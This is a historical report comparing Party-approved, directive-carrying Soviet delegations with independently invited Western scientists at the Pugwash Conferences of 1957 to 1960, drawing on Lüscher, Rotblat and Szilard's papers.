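# State-selected Soviet delegations and independent Western scientists at Pugwash

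## Pugwash and its two ways of choosing participants

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs (Pugwash) are private meetings at which scientists from rival states discuss nuclear weapons and other dangers. The first took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, and the series continues today. Throughout the Cold War, Soviet and Western scientists met at the conferences under the rule that everyone attends as an individual.

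Western scientists mostly came to Pugwash because a colleague had invited them and they wanted to go, while Soviet scientists came because the Communist Party had approved them. The Soviet scientists also carried directives, which were written instructions on what to argue, propose and oppose. This raises the question of what the two groups could usefully say to each other. Recent meetings on artificial intelligence between Chinese and Western participants have raised the same question, along with that of who sent the participants.

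### From the manifesto to the first conference

On 9 July 1955 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement, later known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, at a press conference in London. Its eleven signatories, most of them Nobel laureates, included Albert Einstein, who had died in April, shortly after signing. They warned that the hydrogen bomb had put the survival of the human race in doubt, and they called on scientists to hold a conference to discuss what to do. Only one of the eleven, the physicist Leopold Infeld of Poland, came from a communist country.

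No Soviet scientist signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, though Russell had tried to get one. In April 1955 he sent a draft to the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who asked for a meeting to edit the final text. The historian Fabian Lüscher, who worked from the records of the Soviet Pugwash group, describes this reply as cautiously positive. The Presidium of the party's Central Committee, the small group at the top of the Soviet system, had confirmed the reply, so the country's rulers were involved even before the first conference. Russell went ahead without the edits.

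The conference took place two years later. Russell and his colleagues had planned to hold it in New Delhi, but called it off when the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising broke out in late 1956. They then turned to Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist who had offered to pay for a meeting at his house in Pugwash, his birthplace. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came. The Americans were the largest group, with seven, while the Soviet Union and Japan had three participants each. Britain and Canada had two each, and Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland had one each. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb project, ran Pugwash for its first sixteen years. In *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat, 2001), he recalls that he and his colleagues thought of the meeting as a single event, with a better than even chance of ending in a quarrel.

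At the end of the conference, the participants agreed to continue meeting and set up a Continuing Committee, which ran Pugwash between conferences and decided whom to invite. Its first five members were Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell from Britain, the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch from the United States, and Skobeltsyn.

The rule that participants attend as individuals dates from when the conference was first planned. In October 1956 Russell met Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, in the Welsh village of Chirk. According to Topchiev's notes, which Lüscher found in the Academy's archive, Russell told him that the participants would meet as scientists and not as politicians, pass resolutions unanimously, and keep disputed political questions off the agenda. The organisation's own history, reprinted as the Nobel Prize's *Pugwash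 Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, states the settled rule that people always take part in their private capacity and never as representatives of governments or organisations.

A rule that participants speak only as individuals is attractive because scientists can suggest ideas without committing anyone else to them, and governments can hear about those ideas without having to respond. But the rule does not stop a government from choosing who attends or telling them what to say.

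### The Western route: an invitation and someone else's money

Western scientists usually came to Pugwash after other people had informally discussed inviting them. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe how the Continuing Committee drew up its invitation lists, often from word-of-mouth recommendations by past participants. Committee members discussed likely names by letter, by telephone, and privately at scientific meetings. Pugwash had no membership to apply for, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another.

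From 1958 the committee also encouraged scientists to form national groups. Ten existed by 1962. They helped find suitable people in their own countries and took turns hosting, using money they raised locally.

The early money was private. Eaton paid for the first meeting and several later ones. According to Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, three American members of Pugwash wrote to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1960 that he had funded three conferences in Canada and contributed substantially to a fourth, in Austria. By then he had become an embarrassment. Many Americans thought his campaigning pro-Soviet, and the committee cut its ties with him for fear of looking partisan. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) also lists an Austrian foundation and various anonymous donors. The organisers saved on fares by meeting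 just before or after large scientific congresses in the same city. Funding became somewhat more official in the 1960s, when the host country's science academy generally paid for the annual conference.

Other scientists chose the Western participants, though not at random. The committee wanted eminent people and a spread of political views from left to right, and it was glad to have some participants with friends in government. A Western physicist who was invited could accept without anyone approving his views, or decline.

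### The Soviet route: Academy, party, exit permission

A Soviet scientist needed the consent of several bodies, beginning with the Academy of Sciences. As *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* explains, the Academy's institutes housed most of the country's academic research, beyond the influence of the ministry that ran the universities. The Academy conferred the titles of many leading scientists and also ran the institutes where they worked.

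The Academy was powerful at home, but it could not conduct its own foreign relations. The Central Committee decided which international bodies it could join and whom it could send abroad. *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*, by da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, gives an example. In 1945 the president of the international chemists' union invited the Academy to nominate a vice-president, an honorary post. The proposal passed through at least four lower levels of bureaucracy before the Central Committee approved it and the candidate in July 1946. A government minister had vouched in writing that the candidate knew no secrets of the military chemical industry.

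Approval could come with instructions. Soviet astronomers going to a congress in Zurich in 1948 had orders to seek recognition of Russian as an official language and to oppose any use of the meeting for "reactionary political purposes". Lüscher confirms that such briefing was usual for Soviet delegations to all kinds of scientific conferences. The directives for Pugwash were therefore standard Soviet procedure, although the meeting's founders had asked for something else.

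In Stalin's last years the procedure became so slow that permission almost always arrived after the conference deadline, and Soviet scientists almost stopped attending international meetings. This changed quickly after his death in March 1953. In August 1955 four members of the Academy attended a London conference on the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. The Academy's vice-president and a deputy foreign minister had put the delegation together, and the Central Committee's Presidium had endorsed it without objection. The Presidium also approved the Soviet delegation to Nova Scotia two years later.

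The career of Topchiev, who led both groups, shows how closely the two hierarchies were connected. He joined the party in 1932 and was a deputy minister before he rose in the Academy. He often linked the Academy's governing board, also called the Presidium, with the party's Presidium. He reported to the Central Committee on his trips, sometimes to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev himself.

Each traveller also needed permission to leave the country. A Soviet scientist who told his life story to Centropa, an oral-history archive, recalls a commission of the local party committee that looked into people's biographies and asked "idiotic questions". At one point he lost the right to travel and could talk to his American colleagues only when they visited. He got it back because a former supervisor pressed the foreign department to have its KGB representatives arrange it. The supervisor worked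 in the Academy Presidium and chaired the commission that allocated flats to the Academy's staff.

The same few institutions provided work, housing, titles and trips abroad, and could take them away, which helps explain why travel worked as a privilege. The physicist Sergei Polikanov is a late and severe example. *Right to Leave, September 1977-November 1978 (51.16)* (2021), from an English edition of A Chronicle of Current Events, a bulletin compiled by Soviet dissidents, describes a plan in the early 1970s for him to run experiments at CERN, the European physics laboratory in Geneva. CERN's scientists and the leaders of his own institute supported the plan. By September 1978, a laboratory's academic council was asking the state to strip him of both his higher degrees. There were also requests for the Academy to withdraw his title and for the prize committee to take back his Lenin Prize.

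Even eminent Soviet scientists needed the government's permission to travel abroad. Time's *Soviet Union a Travel Permit for Sakharov* describes a week in 1988 when the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov was elected to the Academy Presidium and announced that the government had tentatively agreed to let him visit the United States.

Rotblat did not believe that every Soviet delegate recited a script out of fear. By his account, the Academy was anxious to match the standing of the Western participants, so it used its influence to send its best people, some of whom spoke their minds whether or not they agreed with official policy. Kraft and Sachse instead emphasize that the state chose these scientists because it judged them politically reliable, and that officials briefed them before conferences and debriefed them afterwards. The two accounts are closer than they look, since a government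 may well send a distinguished scientist whom it also trusts. But listeners could not easily tell whether a delegate was speaking as an eminent scientist or as a trusted representative of the state at a given moment.

### Undertakings, relays and judgements

What can a participant in such a meeting deliver? It helps to keep three things apart.

- An **undertaking** is a promise that binds someone to act.
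- A **relay** carries an idea or a message from the meeting to people who can decide on it.
- A **personal judgement** is the speaker's own view of what is true or what would be wise.

Nobody at Pugwash, Soviet or Western, could make commitments on behalf of a government. A delegate's directives set out what he could say but gave him no authority to sign anything.

Soviet participants were, perhaps surprisingly, better placed to relay ideas from Pugwash to their government. Rotblat and Rabinowitch were outsiders in London and Washington, and often had to rely on better-connected colleagues to get a hearing. Soviet delegates had to report to the Academy Presidium afterwards, and someone like Topchiev could reach the top of the party. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength": scientists in the centralised Soviet system had less room to dissent but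 more direct access to those in power. Their reports could also be distorted, however. Lüscher finds that Soviet scientists reporting to Moscow often stressed the points on which Pugwash and the party agreed.

Western participants could offer their personal judgement most freely, while a Soviet speaker's was harder to recognise. In an invented example, an American physicist at a conference dinner in 1958 asks a Soviet chemist how many foreign inspectors Moscow would tolerate at a test site. The chemist says, "We could live with two," and asks the same about Washington. The American replies in the same words, but his answer is easier to recognise as a personal judgement than the chemist's.

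The same sentence is evidence of different things depending on who says it. Suppose the American starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that Moscow would accept two inspectors. He guesses that an instructed delegate would say the sentence 60% of the time if Moscow were willing, and only 10% of the time if it were not. Bayes' rule then takes him from 20% to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. Now suppose the Soviet chemist starts with the same 20% for Washington. He knows that the American speaks for himself and would say much the same thing whatever Washington thought, perhaps 50% of the time if it were willing and 40% if it were not. He moves from 20% to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.32), or about 24%. This tells him almost nothing about American policy, but if the American knows the subject, the chemist may have learned something from his opinion about whether two inspectors would be enough to catch a cheat.

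The result depends on the 10%. If Moscow would have its delegates offer two inspectors for a good headline whether or not it was willing to accept them, the offer is equally likely either way and the American should stay at 20%. This was a reasonable worry, because Kraft and Sachse write that the Soviet leadership saw Pugwash as a resource for advancing its interests, and that the Western organisers knew it. An instructed speaker's statements are informative about his government only to the extent that his instructions follow its real intentions.

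Rotblat recalls an occasion when Topchiev's instructions seemed to conflict with his own judgement. In 1960 the Soviet government was planning a world congress on disarmament in Moscow and wanted Pugwash to send delegates. Topchiev formally put the request to the Continuing Committee. A few members were inclined to accept, but Rotblat argued hard that joining an obvious propaganda exercise would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee declined. Afterwards, Rotblat says, Topchiev took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal. The account rests on Rotblat's memory alone, was published some forty years later, and flatters him. If it is accurate, Topchiev presented a request that he privately opposed, and only someone he trusted enough to tell in private could have known.

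### Independence is a matter of degree

In this report, *state-selected participants* means the Soviet delegates, whose ruling party approved their attendance and prepared their position. *Independent participants* means most of the Westerners, who came by choice and invitation, without official instructions. The second label needs some care because officials in Washington and London began to find the conferences useful in the early 1960s. Kraft and Sachse describe governments that "began to dispatch their representatives" to them, usually scientific or policy advisers. Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner came from the United States, and Solly Zuckerman and John Cockcroft came from Britain, all of them close to their governments. Rotblat says that Western governments, too, tried to use Pugwash for their own purposes once they had decided it was genuine.

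An adviser counts as independent here if he attends on a colleague's invitation and says what he thinks, regardless of what he later tells his minister, but not if a ministry sends him with a position to present. Many participants fall somewhere in between, and the records do not always show where.

The usual diplomatic terms do not fit both sides of Pugwash equally well. *Track II* means unofficial talks between private citizens of rival states on matters their governments decide. *Track 1.5* means talks in which officials take part, usually in a private capacity, alongside people who hold no office. Historians commonly class Pugwash as Track II, which is about right for the Western participants in 1957. Soviet participation was already more official. For this reason, the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman, whom Kraft and colleagues cite, doubted in 1971 that Pugwash was consistently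 a non-governmental organisation.

Because the labels tell us so little, we need to ask three questions about each case. Who chose the speakers? Could they make a commitment, pass on a message, or only give their own judgement? And what could a listener who knew both of these things learn from what they said?

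## The Soviet delegations of 1957–1959: selection, instructions and reports

The Central Committee's Presidium approved four people for the trip to the first Pugwash conference. Three took part as scientists, and Lüscher (2020), in *Party, Peers, Publicity*, names them as Topchiev, Skobeltsyn and the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin. The fourth was Vladimir Pavlichenko, who was in his early thirties and went as translator and Topchiev's aide. He also watched the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet security service.

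Later delegations went through much the same cycle of approval, directives and reports. We can learn a good deal from the resulting papers about what the party wanted from Pugwash, but rather less about what the delegates thought.

### The leader and the interpreter

Topchiev, who led the group, had been a professor of organic chemistry in Moscow and then deputy minister of higher education. He next became the Academy's chief scientific secretary and held that post until he died in December 1962. The historian Alexander Vucinich, whom Lüscher quotes, writes that Topchiev's job in the early 1950s was to protect and carry out Stalin's designs for "an ideological and nationalistic bastion of Soviet science". This background was odd for a member of an international network of individual scientists, but excellent for someone the party had to trust abroad.

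Russell had already seen the limits of what Topchiev would say when they met in Wales on 25 October 1956, two days after the Hungarian uprising began. Russell asked him what he made of it. According to Topchiev's own notes, he replied that he could hardly give a correct account, because he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other. This may simply have been tact, but it is also what we should expect from a man who did not yet know his government's position and did not intend to guess it.

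Lüscher relies on earlier studies by Bernd Kubbig and Lawrence Wittner for information about Pavlichenko's work for the KGB. The participant lists in Pugwash (1958) do not include Pavlichenko for the first two conferences. The list for the third includes him among ten Soviet participants, at the same Academy address as Topchiev, and he is the only one listed as plain "Mr." He watched the conferences for the KGB and was also one of their first historians, co-writing three Soviet books about Pugwash. In September 1986, a letter from the Geneva office of Pugwash (1986) mentioned that he was back in Geneva for the negotiations there.

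Westerners who spoke no Russian needed an interpreter to talk privately with delegates who spoke no English. Pavlichenko, the Soviet delegation's interpreter, was therefore well placed to hear some of the conversations in which a delegate might have strayed from the official line.

### From Nova Scotia to the House of Unions

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had once written directly to Stalin and would later write to Khrushchev, was one of the Americans at the first conference. In *Leo Szilard: The First Pugwash*, he recalls fearing that the Soviet delegates would recite their government's published views, leaving the Americans almost no choice but to recite Washington's. He learned most from informal conversation, in which a man could "respond with a frown or a smile without having to say anything".

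Szilard (1957) had written up the conference by 22 July in *Memorandum based on a meeting held on the initiative of Bertrand Russell*. He chose the readers himself, and his mailing list included Senator Hubert Humphrey, the columnist Walter Lippmann, Dean Rusk (then president of the Rockefeller Foundation), and Topchiev.

Topchiev gave his own report to the Academy Presidium on 9 August, under a title that called the participants "fighters for peace". He mentioned fierce disagreements on political questions, especially between the American and Soviet delegates, but did not go into them. He focused instead on the "common language" that scientists from different social systems could find when they discussed the vital interests of mankind. Lüscher explains that Topchiev needed the first point to assure the Presidium that the delegates had conceded nothing on matters such as the international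 control of nuclear material, and the second to give it a reason to send them again.

By then the party had already decided what to do with the conference. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, had noticed that a growing number of scientists around the world opposed nuclear tests. He proposed that the party use this movement to reinforce its own demand for complete disarmament, since the public took scientists' opinions seriously. On 2 August the Central Committee agreed and ordered three measures:

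- The press would cover Pugwash extensively.
- A large conference on banning nuclear weapons would meet in the Soviet Union as soon as possible.
- The Soviet participants in Pugwash would use their personal contacts with Western colleagues to promote it.

On the party's orders, 198 Soviet scientists had signed a five-page statement by 13 August. It supported their government's June 1957 proposal to suspend nuclear tests without any inspection, and it mentioned Pugwash as a positive step. On 16 August Topchiev published an article in *Pravda*, and Skobeltsyn published an almost identical one in *Izvestiia*. On 6 September, five weeks after the Central Committee's decision, more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in the House of Unions in Moscow. The chemist Nikolai Semenov, a Nobel laureate, told them that Soviet scientists were happy that their government shared their view of atomic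 weapons, although the party had ordered the August statement of support. The meeting's resolution called for peace but also referred to the recent Soviet tests of intercontinental missiles, a reminder of Soviet strength.

The Western participants in Pugwash had signed a much more limited statement. It was issued from Nova Scotia as the unanimous view of the scientists who signed it (Pugwash 1957), and Szilard is not listed among the Americans, although he attended. A Soviet reader who saw praise for Pugwash in a statement supporting an uninspected test ban could easily conclude that the foreigners at Pugwash supported one too. The Central Committee's third measure was more personal, since it used friendships a few weeks old for publicity.

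Cyrus Eaton, who had paid for the conference, received similar treatment. Aleksandr Shveitser, a Soviet translator who worked at many of the conferences, recalled in his memoirs that Soviet leaders did not take Eaton's offers to mediate between the superpowers seriously. They still wanted to use his goodwill for propaganda.

The campaign did Pugwash some good as well as harm. Topchiev told *Pravda*'s readers that scientists understood the consequences of atomic war better than anyone else, which Lüscher reads as a claim to authority for scientists themselves. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that November, Rabinowitch summarized the Soviet press reaction optimistically. He may have been too generous, but after praising Pugwash in its newspapers for a month, the party would have found it awkward to forbid the next trip.

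### Twelve pages for Lac Beauport

The second conference met at Lac Beauport in Quebec from 31 March to 11 April 1958. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, the previous October. In March, having just finished a series of nuclear tests, it announced that it would stop testing whether or not other countries did. The United States was about to begin a major series of tests in the Pacific.

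Topchiev, Skobeltsyn and Kuzin went again, together with the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov and Pavlichenko. The Academy Presidium issued their twelve pages of directives, but Lüscher also attributes them to the party, because the party controlled the Academy's decisions about Pugwash. The delegation's most important task was to "mobilize scientists" to fight for a ban on nuclear weapons and an end to nuclear tests.

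The delegates were to open with a statement about the international situation and then present "their" proposals for reducing the danger of nuclear war. Lüscher puts "their" in quotation marks, which suggests that the proposals were not the delegates' own. They were also to point out that Sputnik had begun a new era in which mankind had to choose between peaceful coexistence and a devastating thermonuclear war. The directives did not need to spell out that a country whose rockets could put a satellite into orbit could in principle send a warhead anywhere on earth.

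Some of the directives dealt with scientific questions. The delegates were to stress that the arms race, for example through fallout from tests, could increase cancer, leukaemia and genetic damage. They were also to start from the position that nuclear materials for peaceful uses do not in themselves threaten health and that peaceful nuclear installations pose no danger. But a dose of radiation does the same harm whether it comes from a bomb or a power station accident. Soviet research on low doses was only just beginning in 1958, so the delegates had no settled finding to report. Kuzin, who worked at the Academy's biophysical institute, received instructions on a subject close to his own field.

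A listener who knew about these instructions would have had to give almost no weight to the delegates' expert reassurance about radiation from reactors, because they would have offered it whatever the evidence showed. Their warning about fallout also needed checking, but it rested on fears that many Western scientists shared.

A Western account survives of how Topchiev carried out his main task of mobilising scientists. *Memorandum* (Szilard, 1958), drafted at the conference on 3 April, summarises the address Topchiev had given the day before. Topchiev argued that the heads of government needed to hold a summit meeting soon, and he suggested that the scientists urge the American government to agree to one.

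Szilard thought the real obstacle was that the United States and its allies could not agree on what to propose at a summit, and he suspected that the American government was divided too. He also thought the United States would have been wiser to accept a Soviet proposal to outlaw the use of atomic weapons. Since it had refused, he looked for an alternative it might accept.

Szilard and Richard Leghorn, an American colonel who ran a company in Boston, had independently concluded that each superpower should pledge to use atomic bombs only inside territory that an enemy had invaded. If North Korean troops crossed into South Korea, for example, the United States could bomb them south of the border, but not airfields or supply centres in the north. Szilard argued that such a rule would favour the defender and stop a local atomic war from spreading. It is doubtful that either side would have kept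 the pledge while losing a war. But because the idea was their own, Szilard and Leghorn could revise or abandon it on the spot if a Soviet colleague found a flaw, whereas Topchiev was not free to do the same with the proposals in his directives.

### Kitzbühel and Baden

The third conference took place in September 1958 in the Austrian resort of Kitzbühel, with a final session in Vienna. The Pugwash Continuing Committee (1959) counted seventy participants from twenty countries. The Soviet side also gained a larger say in running Pugwash through this committee, which decided whom to invite. Skobeltsyn had been its only Soviet member at first, but by March 1959 Topchiev and the geophysicist Evgenii Fedorov, who like him had the party's trust, had joined him.

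Russell had told Topchiev in Wales that disputed political questions would stay off the agenda. But the directives for Kitzbühel told the delegates to get the conference to condemn the United States and Britain for "armed aggression" in the Middle East and to use the conference for "propaganda of the achievements of Soviet science". American forces had intervened in Lebanon that July. Soviet speakers at such meetings could mention the satellites, the world's first nuclear power station and the nuclear-powered icebreaker *Lenin*.

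The fourth conference met in the summer of 1959 at Baden, near Vienna, without Topchiev. All three nuclear powers had stopped testing the previous November, but their negotiators in Geneva were deadlocked over a permanent ban. Under their directives, the Soviet delegates were to insist on the fastest possible end to every kind of test. They were also to "dismantle the unjustified objections" of the Americans and British, who doubted that control measures would work and worried about underground and high-altitude explosions. Rotblat described the discussions as very heated, with American and Soviet participants accusing each other.

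The American objection about detecting small underground explosions was a technical one, and it had some substance. Szilard kept a Time article from July 1958 among his papers, with letters from the University of Chicago (1958), that reports the conclusions of a panel assembled by President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian. The panel agreed that inspectors probably could not detect small underground tests and might miss high-altitude ones, but concluded that the United States could fairly safely try for an agreement. So some of the Americans most favourable to a test ban accepted the objections that the Soviet delegates had orders to dismiss.

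When a Soviet physicist at Baden dismissed these objections, his listeners had little reason to change their minds. If he had instead admitted that small underground tests were hard to detect, he would have been speaking against his instructions, and his listeners could reasonably have concluded that he meant it. Western participants who had read the Soviet position in the newspapers could recognize such a departure without seeing the directives.

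### Khrushchev's telegram and the reports home

At the opening of the Kitzbühel conference, Topchiev read out a telegram of welcome from Khrushchev. In his October report to the Academy Presidium, he wrote that the audience applauded, but that some Western scientists took the telegram as proof that their Soviet colleagues just "repeated the position of the Soviet government". According to Topchiev, his delegation replied that it was colourful evidence of how much influence Soviet scientists had on their government, and the Westerners eventually accepted this view.

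The telegram is poor evidence for either side, because Khrushchev had reason to send one whether he took advice from his scientists or merely found them useful. Two earlier events are better reasons to take Topchiev's answer seriously. Lüscher notes that the Soviet decision in March 1958 to stop testing was partly due to an initiative by Sakharov. Three months before Kitzbühel, Topchiev had also taken an American scientist's proposal to Khrushchev and won approval for it.

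Khrushchev resumed nuclear testing on 30 September, ten days after the final session in Vienna. The United States and Britain had continued their own tests through the summer, which gave him a reason. But whatever influence the delegates had was not enough to save the test suspension they had spent the year promoting abroad.

Topchiev had good reason to make the claim in any case. Western scientists would find his delegation more worth talking to if the government listened to it, and his readers at the Academy would be pleased to hear that he had defended the Academy's reputation. The Americans had a similar incentive to look well connected. In *Article Review Forum No. 852*, Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note that members of the American group sometimes kept in close contact with the White House to improve their standing with foreign colleagues.

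The same report gives Topchiev's view of the Vienna Declaration, a statement of the aims of Pugwash that was read to an audience of 10,000. He wrote that the Soviet point of view had prevailed against forceful opposition and that the wording was a major success for his group. According to Lüscher's summary, the scientists had agreed that nuclear weapons endanger mankind and use up resources that could go to peaceful nuclear research. Few Western participants are likely to have seen this agreement as a defeat.

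In their reports home, the delegates had to show that they had followed their directives, that they had defended their government when the Americans attacked it, and that the trip had been worth making. Lüscher describes the language of these reports with the historian Stephen Kotkin's phrase "speaking Bolshevik", meaning the use of the party's vocabulary to display loyalty to it. Delegates would have been unwise to write that they had enjoyed a frank and friendly week with the Americans.

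Lüscher concludes that the Soviet scientists were loyal both to the party and to their foreign peers, and that they had to satisfy the Soviet public as well. They had to convince Western colleagues that they were concerned scientists with some influence at home, and the Central Committee that Pugwash brought diplomatic and propaganda benefits. They also had to give the press a story in which Soviet science and Soviet policy agreed. Lüscher is probably right that the delegates were not merely the party's standard-bearers. But scientists who simply wanted to keep travelling would also have done much of what the delegates did to keep Pugwash going, and would have written very similar reports.

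We cannot tell from the documents which kind of scientist wrote them. Directives record what delegates were supposed to say. In the reports, delegates claim that they said it, but they would have claimed this whether or not it was true. Neither kind of document would normally include a remark someone made on a walk, and Lüscher himself says that there is little evidence about informal talk at the conferences. This is unfortunate, because Szilard thought he had learned the most from such talk.

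### Szilard's proposal reaches Khrushchev

The best evidence that the Soviet delegates could do more than repeat their instructions is Topchiev's response to a proposal by Szilard. At Lac Beauport, Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists meet unofficially to talk about disarmament. Topchiev welcomed the idea and took it back to Moscow.

There he found allies in Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme, and Efim Slavskii, who ran the nuclear weapons ministry, known by the cover name Ministry of Medium Machine Building. In June 1958 the three men wrote to Khrushchev proposing that the Academy host such a meeting in Moscow. They attached a memorandum on subjects from troop reductions to international trade, in which they wrote that the world, like the atom, had split in two. They asked for less tension in every area of East–West relations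 and a freer exchange of scientists and ideas. On 17 June the Central Committee's Presidium replied favourably and told them to prepare the necessary papers.

Topchiev wrote to Leghorn the next day. His letter, which survives in Szilard's papers alongside those from the University of Chicago, is friendly and fairly informal. He says that he told his colleagues at the Academy about the proposal and that they were interested. He offers to host the Americans as the Academy's guests for two or three weeks from 28 July, asks for their names so that he can help with visas, and sends greetings from himself and Pavlichenko. He does not mention Khrushchev or the Presidium, or say that the Soviet leadership had approved the meeting the day before. Leghorn could have assumed that Topchiev had taken two months to reply because he was busy and had to consult his colleagues.

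Topchiev could therefore promise the Americans a meeting, though nothing about disarmament. He could offer hosts and visas because the people who controlled them had agreed to the meeting.

No one could agree on behalf of the Americans. By 23 June they had a preliminary list that sorted candidates into four columns, from those who had accepted to those who were unavailable or had declined. The organisers gave the State Department two weeks to raise any "violent objections". Szilard had proposed Senator Humphrey as an observer, and Topchiev had accepted him, but Humphrey wrote on 3 July that Congress was sitting too late for him to come. Szilard was relieved, because he had gathered that the State Department would be very unhappy to see major political figures at the meeting in an election year.

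The William C. Whitney Foundation seemed ready to give $5,000, but it needed an institution to apply for the grant. On 8 July the office of a dean at the University of Chicago, where Szilard worked, refused to help with the arrangements. On 16 July a vice-president of the university offered to handle the money as long as nobody used the university's name. He was happy for Szilard to go "under your own steam", but feared that a university delegation would help "propaganda experts of considerable ingenuity" in Moscow. His fear was reasonable after the campaign of August 1957. In Boston, meanwhile, the leaders of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences were leaning towards sponsoring the project.

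On 9 July Leghorn cabled Topchiev to suggest a smaller preparatory meeting in August, or on 28 July if Moscow preferred, with the full discussion to follow in late September. No such meeting took place in 1958, and it is not clear why. One of Szilard's correspondents guessed in mid-July that the crisis in the Middle East might force a delay.

Evangelista's paradox of state strength (see the previous section) is clear here. Topchiev needed one decision from the leadership, and then he could name a date. The Americans could act without asking anyone's permission, but they needed a willing sponsor, a dozen people who were free at the same time, and silence from the State Department. Nobody could order any of these.

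Szilard used this freedom to seek a Soviet diplomat's help for the family of an American weapons designer. Topchiev probably would not have made a similar approach to an American diplomat. On 11 June Szilard wrote to a third secretary at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa about Edward Teller, an old friend who had become the best-known scientific opponent of arms limitation in the United States. Szilard and Topchiev had discussed whether the Soviet Academy might invite Teller for two weeks, hoping that private talks with Soviet physicists would make him less sure of his views. But over dinner Szilard had learned that Hungary would not let Teller's widowed sister leave and that his 76-year-old mother refused to go without her. He wanted advice on how to approach the Hungarian ambassador on their behalf.

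### A paper that Moscow would not print

Szilard tried again in September 1959 with a letter to Khrushchev, enclosing his latest Pugwash paper. He sent it through Topchiev, who had corresponded with him since the first conference. The paper put Topchiev in an awkward position because Szilard assumed that the two superpowers would keep their bombs.

Szilard had explained this approach in a research memorandum of June 1958. He expected that in five or ten years each side would have long-range missiles at bases the other could not destroy, so each could strike back after any attack. He asked which policies would keep this stalemate stable and prevent a war that neither side wanted, and which short-term steps would make those policies impossible later. The Soviet Union officially demanded complete disarmament, which ruled out a stable balance between nuclear powers.

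On 9 October Topchiev passed everything to the Central Committee with a covering letter. He reminded its members that Szilard supported the "balance of terror" and had repeatedly argued for it at Pugwash. According to Topchiev, Szilard was asking for "the legalization of nuclear weapons" and for a cynical list of cities that the two sides could destroy in exchange for each other. Topchiev advised against publishing the paper in the Soviet press because the editors would have to attach a sharp criticism, which would hardly help relations with a Pugwash participant.

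Topchiev sent the Central Committee Szilard's whole paper, but with a hostile summary, so he did not relay the argument entirely faithfully. Condemning the paper himself made it safer to pass on. He also spared Szilard a public attack. We cannot tell whether he did this for Szilard's sake, to protect a useful contact, or to avoid having to answer for forwarding the paper, because his letter would probably have looked the same in each case.

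Khrushchev did not answer the letter of September 1959, but he and Szilard exchanged letters the following year. In September 1960 Szilard (1960) told a correspondent in Washington that a new letter from Topchiev followed from that exchange. The Academy was now ready to host the unofficial talks Szilard had first suggested at Lac Beauport. They took place in Moscow at the end of the year, directly after the sixth Pugwash conference.

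## The Moscow conference of 1960: two accounts of one meeting

The bilateral talks at the end of 1960 followed a Pugwash conference in Moscow. Topchiev had proposed the conference to the Central Committee in October 1959, the month he forwarded Szilard's paper. He wrote that such a conference was important and "politically advantageous for us". The Central Committee agreed, and the Academy became the host.

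Most of what we know about the Soviet side of the meeting comes from *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, edited by Kraft and Sachse (2020). It contains Lüscher's study of the Soviet delegates, a chapter on Czechoslovakia by the historian Doubravka Olšáková, and a commentary by Evangelista. The delegates gave the public and their superiors different accounts of the conference, and it is not obvious which to believe.

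### Why Topchiev wanted the conference in Moscow

By October 1959 Pugwash had held three conferences in Canada and two in Austria, so Soviet scientists could fairly say that it was their turn to host. Sachse reports that the American members of the Continuing Committee publicly gave this reason for choosing Moscow. They had to, because Cyrus Eaton had told a news agency that the conference was going there over the State Department's refusal to let Chinese physicists into the United States. The Americans replied that nobody had yet looked into an American venue.

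Petrova (2025), in *Пагуошская конференция 1960 года в Москве в контексте культурной дипломатии Советского Союза*, treats the conference as Soviet cultural diplomacy and suggests a reason more likely to have persuaded the Central Committee than fairness to Soviet scientists. Many of the foreign guests were opinion leaders in their own countries. In Moscow they could see the Soviet Union's peaceful intentions for themselves, then talk about them at home. A Western physicist who returned impressed would be a more convincing witness than any Soviet delegate because nobody had told him what to say.

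Topchiev may also have needed a political argument because Pugwash had rivals in Moscow. Evangelista found that the Soviet Foreign Ministry, at least in the early years, much preferred organisations more clearly friendly to communism. The obvious candidates were the World Peace Council, a mass organisation under strict Soviet control, and the World Federation of Scientific Workers, an international union of scientists with Western leaders, which the Soviet Union had joined in 1953. The Peace Council would naturally appeal to a foreign ministry because it was unlikely to pass an unwelcome resolution. For the same reason, Western governments could learn almost nothing from its resolutions that they could not have read in *Pravda*.

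Khrushchev eventually overruled the ministry. According to Evangelista, he had met Szilard and corresponded with him, and Szilard's arguments for Pugwash and for bilateral talks had convinced him. The dates only partly fit this explanation. The party's Presidium had approved Pugwash delegations since 1957 and a bilateral meeting in June 1958, and the Central Committee agreed to host the conference before Khrushchev had answered any of Szilard's letters. Khrushchev had already allowed a good deal, though Szilard may well have persuaded him to go further.

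In 1957 Gromyko, the foreign minister, recommended using scientists for an organised international appeal against nuclear tests, which is the kind of thing the Peace Council did. His recommendation does not show that his ministry saw any value in private discussions with Americans.

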